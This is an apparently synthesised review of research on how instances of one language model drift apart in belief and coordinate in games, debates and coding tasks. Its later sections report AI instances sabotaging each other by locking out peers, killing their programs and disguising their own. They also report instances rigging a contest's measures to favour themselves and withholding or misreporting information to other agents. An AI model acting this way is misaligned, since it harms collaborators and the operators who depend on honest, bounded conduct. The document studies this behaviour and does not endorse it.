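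### Learning caution without learning what others know

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, gave people more time to learn. They recruited 280 participants, mostly undergraduates, for seven versions of a market with eight traders. Participants first spent 30 rounds predicting an asset's value from one or two clues, and saw the true value each time. The researchers meant this experience, instead of an announcement, to bring participants close to common knowledge of how the clues related to the value.

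They then traded for 30 rounds. Four of the traders saw one clue and four saw the other, and each named a buying price and a selling price. In some versions, both parties to a trade also received a 5 pence bonus, so a trade could benefit both.

In the first few rounds, people traded about as often without the bonus as with it. After that, trading fell substantially without the bonus but held steady with it. Losses explain much of the fall, because people who had lost money left a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. The fall was largest when the asset's value depended more on the clues and less on chance, which made it harder to blame a loss on bad luck.

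This supports the prediction that trade will stop, but it is weaker evidence that people learned to infer what others knew, because when they did trade, prices came to reflect only modestly more of the private information. Participants had mostly learned that trading was dangerous. A group can stop making expensive mistakes in this way without pooling most of its information.

Angrisani and colleagues also varied what traders knew. In one control version, every trader saw both clues, and in another, one side's information was public. The remaining trade couldn't come from a hope of exploiting private information, so it showed how much people traded out of boredom or because they thought they were supposed to. The researchers used that amount, rather than zero, as their benchmark. Some of the trade in Carrillo and Palfrey's sessions may have had the same causes.

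Markets with a continuous stream of offers can do better. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of experiments that in theory should all have pooled information equally well. Two did so efficiently, one where traders could buy a separate security for each possible state and one where the asset was worth the same to everyone. Forsythe and Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, also found evidence of pooling, in markets they had initially designed to give it the best chance. But even when everyone values an asset equally, each trader keeps their own profits, so these traders did not have identical goals.

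### Bad reasoning or well-founded distrust

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (*Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, 2014) recorded what people looked at before they chose, to find out where the reasoning fails. Their games have three equally likely states, A, B and C. One player learns only whether the state is C, and the other learns only whether it is A. Each then decides whether to bet. If either refuses, both get a fixed payoff. The example below has this structure, with a fixed payoff of 10 and our own numbers.

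| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's payoff if both bet | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Ben's payoff if both bet | 0 | 24 | 6 |

1. If Ben knows the state is A, he refuses, because 0 is less than 10. He doesn't need to think about Anna.
2. If Anna knows the state is A or B, her average payoff from a bet is 17, which looks good. But Ben refuses in A, so she can get a bet only in B, where she receives 4. She should refuse.
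3. If Ben knows the state is B or C, his average is 15. But Anna refuses in B, so he can get a bet only in C, where he receives 6. He should refuse too. To see this, he has to look at his own payoff in A, a state he knows has not occurred.

In the experiment, 58 students from Caltech and UCLA played 40 rounds each. The payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and a player could read one only by holding down a mouse button over its box. The table shows how often the students made the choice that theory predicts. The last two rows leave out cases where averaging the payoffs gives the same choice.

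| Reasoning about the other player | Caltech | UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| One step | 63% | 48% |
| Two steps | 27% | 22% |

Theory predicted that players would bet in some of these games and refuse in others, and players did no worse in one kind than in the other. A taste for betting therefore can't explain their errors.

Some players never looked at the payoffs they needed. In the one-step cases, Caltech students who had looked at all of them chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 15% for those who hadn't. But about two-thirds of the one-step errors at Caltech, and three-quarters at UCLA, came from people who had seen every relevant payoff and still drew the wrong conclusion. Leaving all the payoffs visible in separate sessions made little difference, and neither did multiplying the stakes by five.

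The two-step figures are harder to interpret, because they may include sensible distrust. In our game, Ben refuses to bet in B or C only because he expects Anna to refuse in A or B. If she wrongly bets there with probability w, his expected payoff from betting is

½ × [24w + 10(1 − w)] + ½ × 6 = 8 + 7w,

which is more than 10 when w is above 2/7, or about 29%. Caltech students made the wrong choice in 37% of one-step cases. Against an opponent who bets by mistake that often, Ben should bet, because he can expect 10.6.

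Brocas and colleagues found the same pattern in participants' earnings. The theoretical choice paid best in one-step cases but not in two-step cases. About 12% of participants usually looked at the right payoffs and made the theoretical choice, but they didn't earn the most, because they behaved as if their opponents were more rational than those opponents actually were.

If Ben bets, we therefore can't tell from the bet alone whether he averaged 24 and 6 without thinking about Anna or worked through the whole problem and expected her to make a mistake. The record of which boxes he opened can help, because if he never opened the one with his own payoff in A, he can't have worked out what Anna ought to do.

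Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, tested distrust more directly, with experienced players who already knew a strategy that was certain to win. Some learned how experienced their opponent was, and others saw only how the opponent had played against a computer. In both groups, players who had reason to think their opponent was inexperienced were more likely to give up the certain win and try for a higher payoff. Players understood the game equally well whichever opponent they faced, so the difference came from their beliefs about the opponent.

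Experimenters can also replace the opponent with a computer that participants know will play perfectly. If participants still choose wrongly, distrust of the opponent can't be the reason. Raising the stakes doesn't separate distrust from participants' own reasoning errors as clearly, because it may make people both think harder and expect others to think harder.

The remedy depends on the cause. People who overlook a payoff may need a prompt to look at it, and people who see it but misread what it implies need practice or a worked example. People who distrust others for good reason need the others to improve, and then need to learn that they have. Teaching the theory to one player without telling the rest may only make that player expect too much of everyone else, as the best reasoners in this experiment did.

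### From people to copies

People competed in the betting and trading games, but people who share a goal can also fail to pool their information well. Psychologists study this with a task called a *hidden profile*, in which a group chooses between candidates. The facts that everyone has favour a worse candidate, and the members can discover the better one only by combining facts they hold separately. In one experiment, the members had the same preferences about the candidates' qualities and a financial incentive to choose well, but most groups still picked a worse candidate.

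The main cause was faulty memory. When someone misremembered a fact that everyone had, the others usually corrected it, but nobody could correct a fact that only one person had. Similarly, when one instance of a model summarises a document that the others haven't read, they can't correct its mistakes.

All these experiments control things that are uncertain outside the laboratory. In Carrillo and Palfrey's games, everyone heard how the computer would draw the numbers, so disagreement about the prior can't explain the trades. The payoffs were also known, which rules out most doubts about what the other person wanted. The remaining explanations are mainly how people reason and what they expect of each other's reasoning. Because the experiments supply a prior, they can't show whether instances of a model share one.

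The results on distrust may carry over least. Brocas and colleagues' participants differed widely in how far they reasoned, so a player had to guess what kind of opponent they faced. A copy could instead ask what it would do in the other player's place. If Anna is Ben's copy and he knows he would have bet in her position, he can predict her choice accurately even though her reasoning is poor. He can then take w to be close to 1 and bet with an expected payoff of about 15.

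Errors of inference could be more dangerous among copies than among people, because copies may all make the same one. Suppose all nine people in the urn example were copies that mistook the published average for the answer. They would all report 0.56, the next average would also be 0.56, and they would seem to have reached agreement. In a group of nine different people, one or two might have worked out the correct figure of 0.89, and the others could have asked them why.

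## Experiments measuring belief drift between instances of one model

To measure how far two instances' beliefs have drifted apart, we have to infer what each one believes from its text alone. An instance might put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 10%, then recommend a test that makes sense only if the chance is above 20%. If its answers conflict like this whenever the wording changes, it has no stable belief to compare with another instance's.

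Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this kind of consistency. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of the party game Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent. For example, a model should say yes above a probability of 20% in all of these:

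- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen when a missed case costs four times as much as a needless test.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's 16 answers to a case all depended on a single hidden number, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to one plain question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less consistent and often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision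 was a bet.

This means we can ask two instances of a strong model for a probability and treat any difference between their answers as a difference in belief, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. It doesn't settle whether a language model really has beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder don't claim that it does.

### Drift before any evidence differs

In the same study, Smolin and Wilder then looked at whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance, using 30 cases in each area and two models, Gemma 3 12B and the more capable DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, each model wrote five pieces of reasoning from the same facts. The five differed only because a model picks its words partly at random. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five times after each piece, restarting each time from the end of the reasoning. This gave 25 answers per case, or 750 for each model in each area.

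Answers that followed the same reasoning were closer together than answers that followed different reasoning. About half of the variance within a case came from which piece of reasoning the instance wrote. If the total variance within a case is V, the difference between two answers has variance V when they follow the same reasoning and 2V when they don't, so the typical gap is about 1.4 times as large with different reasoning. If answers to a case have a standard deviation of 0.10, the typical gap is 0.10 within an instance and 0.14 between instances.

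An operator can remove nearly all of the variance in a model's answers by averaging over a hundred instances that each reason from scratch. Averaging a hundred answers from one instance that has already reasoned removes only the half of the variance that comes from the final answer.

A share of the variance doesn't tell us how large the gaps are, since it could be one half even if all 25 answers lay between 0.10 and 0.12. In a further test, with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder used an instance's three probability answers to predict its 13 decisions, and the decisions to predict the probabilities. They then made the same predictions using the answers of another instance that had reasoned separately about the same case. These were usually worse, sometimes by a lot, but still generally better than chance. So instances of one model do have similar beliefs, and each also has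 something of its own. (Smolin and Wilder didn't run either test on the strongest models in their study, which may vary less.)

Ideal learners with a common prior come to hold different beliefs only when their evidence differs. These instances had identical evidence, so they can pool only their reasoning.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that the first few words of a model's response can change how it reasons and how accurate its answer is. An opening such as "Okay" tends to lead to long reasoning that goes back over its own steps, while "To" leads to a shorter, direct argument.

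Models also tend to settle on an answer early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer at once. The small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models produced 41 to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. Models often settle early on wrong answers too, according to *Concise-9B* (2026), so an instance with a wrong answer may spend a long time checking it without correcting it.

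These results imply a limit on how far reasoning can separate copies. On a multiple-choice question, all copies have the same most probable answer before reasoning, and an instance that never changes its answer ends with that one. But the results also suggest that when reasoning does separate two copies, much of the separation happens early, and longer reasoning may not undo it.

Writing an answer down can then make a model more confident in it. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured the probability that two models gave to an option before and after their own choice of that option was in the context. It rose from 46% to 93% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 78% to 99% for Inkling. Qian attributes this rise to the models having stated an answer, not to the debate that followed. The models had also written down their reasons, so some of the increase may reflect useful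 thinking, but they had received no new evidence. Two instances that were both near 46% could easily write down different options, and each might then be over 90% sure of its own.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect. Adding a false statement to the context lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79% to 22%. Accuracy also fell when the added text was only the model's own earlier answer, which a Bayesian would ignore.

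### What reading and argument do

Instances that work for hours also accumulate other people's text in their context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of accumulated context on a model's beliefs. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same question again.

In two of the tasks, Geng and colleagues tried to change the model's views. Models from different companies debated in one, and in the other, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, and each request was one that one model had accepted and another had refused. In the other two tasks, which were not meant to persuade, a model either read political and historical texts of up to 80,000 words or researched the same topics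 on the web. Geng and colleagues then measured its position on 51 political questions on topics such as gun control.

This table shows the share of stated answers that changed. The persuasion column is for arguments based on factual information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
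| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Research probably had less effect than reading because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries. But stated answers can understate the change. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each action implied a position. After research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions but only 1.7% of its stated answers, and Grok 4 changed 24.7% of its actions.

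Longer exposure didn't always mean a larger shift. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated answers changed within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing up to the tenth. Geng and colleagues also compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of reading. Conservative texts generally had more effect the longer they were. Progressive texts changed an answer either early or not at all, perhaps because the models' answers already leaned that way.

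The books may not have changed the model's answers by providing evidence. Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the survey topics. In a test on a few texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts and 83 to 90% with those sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than the relevant facts in it. Their method finds sentences with similar wording, so it could have left important arguments in place. But if they are right, two copies of a model that had read different books could share every relevant fact and still disagree.

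### From a shift to a gap

Two copies of a model can both shift from their starting answers and still agree with each other, for example if they read the same book and change the same answers. We estimate the range of possible disagreement with our own calculation. Suppose two copies start with the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and each changes 27.2% of them, as Grok 4 did after reading.

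| How the changes are related | Questions on which the copies now differ |
|---|---|
| Both change the same answers | 0% |
| Only one copy has read anything | 27.2% |
| Each answer changes independently | 39.6% |
| They change different answers | 54.4% |

The outcome in the last row could occur if one copy reads a conservative book and the other a progressive one, since each book would mostly change answers that started on the other side. If each copy shifted by 1.7%, as GPT-5 did after research, the two would differ on at most 3.4% of questions.

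Some of each shift may also be noise. As Qian points out, an answer can change simply because someone asks the question again.

### Debate among newer models

Geng and colleagues studied only models from 2025. In 2026 experiments with newer models, Qian found much less change in debate. In one arrangement, two or three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered an opinion question separately, then replied to each other's arguments for four or five turns. Other groups mixed different models. Across all arrangements, members ended with the option they started with in 92 to 97% of comparisons.

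Qian also secretly told one member of a mixed pair to oppose whatever the other had just said. The other member usually disagreed in response, but changed its own option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

Qian's study isn't a strict replication, and we can't conclude from it that models became harder to move. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that divided the models and ran longer debates. Qian's GPT-5.6 Terra instances had little to argue about, because they strongly agreed with 87 to 92% of each other's messages when given no instruction about tone. They could also change their minds. In two-member debates, an instance that first met resistance and then strongly agreed with it changed its option all 16 times. Qian describes one member that switched because the other pointed out how people ordinarily read the question, which it had not considered.

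Qian's explanation is that members with the same context rarely have anything new to tell each other. This suggests that debate would help copies more if they had worked separately on different material, though Qian hasn't tested that.

Larger models may be more resistant to outside opinions. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tended to follow beliefs stated in their context less often than smaller ones, though the pattern was less clear for Llama 3. This resistance helps copies of a model keep similar beliefs when outside opinions are wrong, but it may also make them slower to learn from each other.

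### The same answer with a different future

Two instances can give the same probability and then respond differently to the same new evidence. As in Aumann's coin example, the same probability can be based on few tosses or many, and one more toss should move an estimate based on few tosses much further than one based on many.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the *content* of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its *weight*. If an estimate p has weight w, and m new tosses contain a share s of heads, the updated estimate is roughly

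(w × p + m × s) / (w + m).

Li and colleagues showed models 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. A Bayesian would treat the two as the same evidence, with a weight of 64. They then added 16 new tosses to both.

Six models that could be examined closely were tested with lists and summaries of earlier tosses that had produced almost the same estimate. In four of the models, new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In a fifth, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. The format made no difference in the sixth model, but it did when the question was worded differently. Across nine openly available models, the 64 earlier tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a list, and as much as 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Models with 397 billion parameters came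 no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

Suppose Anna and Ben are instances of Qwen3.8-27B. Anna has the list and Ben has the summary, and both start with an estimate of 0.50. When Li and colleagues asked this model how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, they measured a weight of 38 for the list and 151 for the summary. Anna and Ben then see the same 16 new tosses, four of which are heads. By the formula, Anna moves to 0.43 and Ben to 0.48, while the correct estimate is 0.45.

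In practice, one instance of a model commonly has only a summary of earlier work while another has the full record. This can happen when an instance's context fills up, because a summary often replaces the record and a new instance may start from that summary. Asking both instances for their current opinion wouldn't reveal this difference.

Reasoning before answering can largely remove the difference between a summary and a list. When three of the models worked through the problem in writing first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and 64 earlier tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, the error carried through to its answer. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight near 64. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons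 first, which may explain its result. Coin tosses are a convenient test because the correct weight is known exactly, whereas the correct weight for a page of notes on a software fault is much harder to determine.

Instances can also diverge after hearing the same news if they differ in how much they trust its source. In a preliminary test with six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measured how an accusation in Werewolf changed a model's suspicions. The models became more suspicious of the accused player if they trusted the accuser, and less suspicious if they didn't. The same accusation could therefore make one copy of a model more suspicious and another less so, if the two had different histories. In the simulations of scientific polarization described earlier, distrustful scientists only gave less weight to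 a colleague's results or ignored them.

### Where copies make the same choice

Against all this, instances of one model often behave more alike than people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples from experiments with its Claude models:

- Thirty agents came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
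- Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" for their first story, in more than one run.
- When a group of agents each had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile itself.
- In a repeated game where agents gained by cooperating, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

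If we pick two of the thirty agents at random, the chance that both used that branch name is (18 × 17) / (30 × 29), or about 35%. This is high given how many names were possible, but in most pairs at least one agent chose a different name.

These cases are striking, but they don't show how often such cases occur. They mostly concern habits and taste, and agents that share a habit of naming things can still disagree about where a fault lies. The thirty agents had just started, so their contexts had little time to diverge. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in ordinary use, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

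The examples are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. Their figure of one half is a share of the variation that remains when instances consider the same case, and that variation may be small. A model's training may give its instances much the same starting point, while the text each then writes or reads moves them away from it.

Agents can make the same choice without working together. Eighteen agents that choose the same branch name are likely to interfere with each other's work. The agents that built similar programs also ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

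### How fast instances drift

In these experiments, the kind of text mattered more than the amount, so they don't give a single rate of drift per token. Ten rounds of debate changed over half of GPT-5's answers on disputed questions, while reading texts of up to 80,000 words changed 13.5% of its answers on political questions.

| What enters the context | Amount | Measured change | How it grows with length |
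|---|---|---|---|
| The instance's own reasoning (Smolin and Wilder) | One piece of reasoning | About half of the variance within a case | Probably mostly early |
| Debate on disputed questions (Geng and colleagues) | Ten rounds | 24 to 55% of stated answers | In related persuasion tests, answers change early and actions later |
| Debate among newer models (Qian) | Four or five turns | 3 to 8% of chosen options | No larger in the longer debates |
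| Political texts (Geng and colleagues) | Up to 80,000 words | 7 to 27% of stated answers | Depends on the text |
| Web research (Geng and colleagues) | One research report | 2 to 11% of stated answers | Not measured |

Drift over a long conversation may also level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) followed three older models through conversations of eight to ten turns and compared their next-word predictions with those of GPT-4.1. The difference fluctuated around a stable level, and reminding the models of their goal generally lowered it. This doesn't show that instances of one model stay close to each other, because two instances could be equally far from GPT-4.1 and still be far apart.

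None of these experiments tests the most hopeful part of the theory, that the gap between ideal learners eventually shrinks as they keep observing the same fixed fact. Political books and moral debates don't supply repeated observations of one fact, so there is no reason to expect reading more of them to bring instances back together. A fair test would give many instances separate samples of evidence about a question with a known answer, and ask each for a probability after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. It would also have to show them all the same new evidence at each stage, because they might give the same answer while weighing the evidence differently.

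## Experiments on whether instances of one model can coordinate

An instance whose beliefs have diverged from those of its copies can still work well with them if it can predict what they will do. It seems well placed to do so, because it can work out what it would do in their position. Researchers have tested how well copies of one model coordinate this way, both in games without messages and in tasks where the copies can talk.

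### Games without messages

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play one-shot games with copies of themselves. Each instance knew the payoffs and that the other player was the same model, and chose an action with no messages or earlier rounds to learn from. The researchers scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies (possibly random) where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

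Copies did well when both players gained by choosing the same action. Some small open models came close to the two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. But when both players gained by choosing different actions, several open models scored below −0.5, because the two copies tended to make the same choice.

Copies of a model with the same context find it hard to make different choices. If two instances each independently pick the first of two options with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If the model always gives the same answer, its copies always succeed when they need to match and always fail when they need to differ. If p = 1/2, they succeed half the time at either task.

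They can do better if something distinguishes them. The instances played as Player 1 and Player 2, and copies that know their numbers can use a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies evidently found some way to differ.

Anthropic saw the same problem on a larger scale when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all sent requests as fast as they could. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

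Larger groups also did worse in Sinishaw and colleagues' games. The researchers put four to six copies into two teams, though they tested only the open models because of the cost. When each agent could choose from three actions, most of these models scored below zero in nearly every type of game.

Some of the two-player games are relevant to Kulveit's argument that copies can cooperate by treating their own choices as evidence of each other's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, well above the zero that two selfish players would get. But the researchers told every instance that it was playing a copy, so we can't tell whether the models would have cooperated as much with a player that wasn't one.

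### Arbitrary conventions

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, did compare instances that knew they were playing a copy with instances that didn't. In their main game, Anna sees either a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess which. A right guess earns them 10 together, and a wrong one costs them 10. Anna can turn a light on or leave it off for free, but they haven't agreed what the light means. She can also pay 5 to remove a wall so that Ben sees the animal, which leaves them with a certain 5. (Either of them can end the game early for a small reward.)

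If Ben always guesses, and reads the light as Anna intends with probability c, the expected payoff from signalling is 10c − 10(1 − c). This is more than 5 only if c is above 0.75. The rules don't favour either meaning of the light, so partners who know nothing about each other should remove the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, so two of its instances interpreted the signal the same way. The choice was arbitrary: in one game, Gemini found no inherent reason in its reasoning to prefer either meaning, but still turned the light on for a cat. The convention failed with other models, such as GPT-5.2, which treated "on" as naturally meaning dog.

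Most other models had no consistent convention, even with their own copies. Several, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Ben learned nothing from it. If the two animals are equally likely, guessing earns zero on average.

Telling the models that their partner was an identical instance made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and in the rest it turned the light on for both animals. It behaved as if a copy was certain to understand its signal, although it had no consistent signal. Such copies have a false belief about each other's beliefs, and being told that they share weights makes them more confident in it.

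More capable models aren't reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues got the models to remove the wall consistently with a short instruction to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one. In other games, the same instruction made the models too cautious to develop a convention when they had the chance. Someone who controls every instance can more simply write the meaning of the light into every instance's instructions.

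### What messages can and can't fix

Some coordination is impossible without messages, however good the model is. *GenCoord* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two agents in the building game Minecraft. Anna has an order for a crafting table, but only Ben can see which of them has to make it. She should hand over planks if Ben has to make it, or the finished table if she has to.

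Both cases look the same to Anna, and we can suppose they are equally likely. Let x be the probability that she hands over planks and y the probability that she hands over a table. She succeeds with probability (x + y)/2, which is at most one half because x + y can't exceed 1. With m equally likely tasks that look the same to her, no two of which share an acceptable action, the limit is 1/m. Shared weights don't help, because Anna lacks a fact that only Ben has.

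When the agents could talk, they nearly always succeeded. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 766 of 768 trials using ordinary dialogue. They completed all 768 using a compact format in which each agent states what it will do and what its partner should do next. Dialogue required 2.8 times as much generated text as the compact format.

Zhu and colleagues also gave agents misleading feedback about who had to do the crafting. The agents formed 403 agreements in 480 trials and carried out every one, so an observer who checked only whether they kept their agreements would have seen no problem. But none of the trials met the original order, compared with 87% when the feedback was correct.

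These were easy conditions, with two agents, reliable messages and two possible assignments for each task. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of 4 to 16 copies in which each agent could message only its neighbours. The table shows how often two of the stronger models solved each problem.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 100% | 99% |
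| Elect one leader | 96% | 89% |
| Form pairs until nobody can pair up with a free neighbour | 55% | 75% |
| Join groups so that no two neighbours share one | 58% | 62% |

The models did fairly well at electing a leader, even though this gives one agent a different role, perhaps because the agents have names and only have to agree on one name. To divide into groups, every agent has to make its own decision, which must fit the decisions of all its neighbours. Performance also fell as the networks grew. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

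### Writing software together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination on programming tasks, which are less tidy than these puzzles and closer to most real work. It has 652 tasks built from 12 widely used software libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Two agents each implement one feature in their own copy of the code, and they can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their combined changes pass the tests for both features.

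Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, where pairs did unusually well, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but they succeeded no more often than agents that couldn't communicate. Messages did reduce clashes between edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, edits clashed in 29% of cases, compared with 52% otherwise. But agents that had agreed who would edit which lines could still write code that didn't work together. In one case, the agents never discussed what values their shared settings should have.

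Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and attributed 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions, and 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised. The largest share, 42%, came from wrong expectations about the partner. In these cases, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. With only 50 cases, the true value of this last share could plausibly be from about 28% to 56%.

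These wrong expectations differ from Anna's in Minecraft because the agent received the message but didn't update on it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that part of the cause may be training, which teaches models to distrust claims they can't check. An agent working on its own copy of the code can't check what its partner says it has done. If so, the agents resemble the distrustful scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, even though both agents run the same model.

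Anthropic tested much larger groups, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and were free to organise themselves. One measure of their coordination is the share of proposed changes that ended up in the finished code. This share fell as the swarm grew, most steeply for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

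Newer models got most of their changes accepted, but agents running Opus 4.8 did so mainly by avoiding one another's files, as did those running Mythos Preview. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared work. In some runs, Anthropic named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, which made little difference. This is some evidence against Dai's picture of a company whose copies serve one chief executive almost without friction. But all the games were bad, so the results may reflect the models' skill at designing games as much as their ability to coordinate.

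Large groups do better when the work divides into independent parts. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task in which one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. The agents built their own tools, specialised, and found 266 flaws. In the core code, they found about as many flaws per unit of text generated as agents that worked alone on assigned sections. The agents working alone found 21 flaws in total, 9 of which the group had missed.

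### False beliefs about motives

In another Anthropic experiment, three instances of one model each received an order to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each had four hours and initially did not know about the others. Their instructions conflicted, so their goals were not identical, but each instance also came to believe, wrongly, that the others were impeding it on purpose.

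All the models Anthropic tested quickly made this assumption and began to sabotage each other. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. In fact, each was only following an ordinary order, and each had evidence from its own case that an agent might undo someone else's work without ill will.

Some instances recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked for a human to decide. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended. However, Mythos 5 instances often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

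Anna and Ben's test from the first section separates the instances' mistaken beliefs from their conflicting orders. If the instances pooled their evidence, they would correct their beliefs about each other's motives, but their orders would still be incompatible, so they would need a bargain or a decision from outside. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to a speed contest between the three versions. The instance writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own version, and the losing instances gave up their orders.

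Identical instructions don't guarantee identical goals either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten instances of one model to maximise the group's total revenue. To complete its tasks, each instance needed information that others held, and sharing it carried no penalty. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks they could have completed with perfect cooperation, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

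To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues had the system answer every request for information automatically. Groups of o3 and of GPT-5-mini then reached about 95%, so the instances could request and use the information they needed. GPT-5-mini had been answering only 45% of requests truthfully. The researchers conclude that some models withhold information even though they gain nothing by it. A small bonus for sharing made such models more cooperative.

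The evidence against o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its groups' output fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent all the requests for them. Perhaps its instances struggled with the larger number of requests. Still, the results for GPT-5-mini suggest that some failures to coordinate in other experiments may come from the instances' goals as well as their beliefs.

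### Whether debate leads to the truth

In a debate, instances answer a question separately, read each other's answers and arguments, and then answer again.

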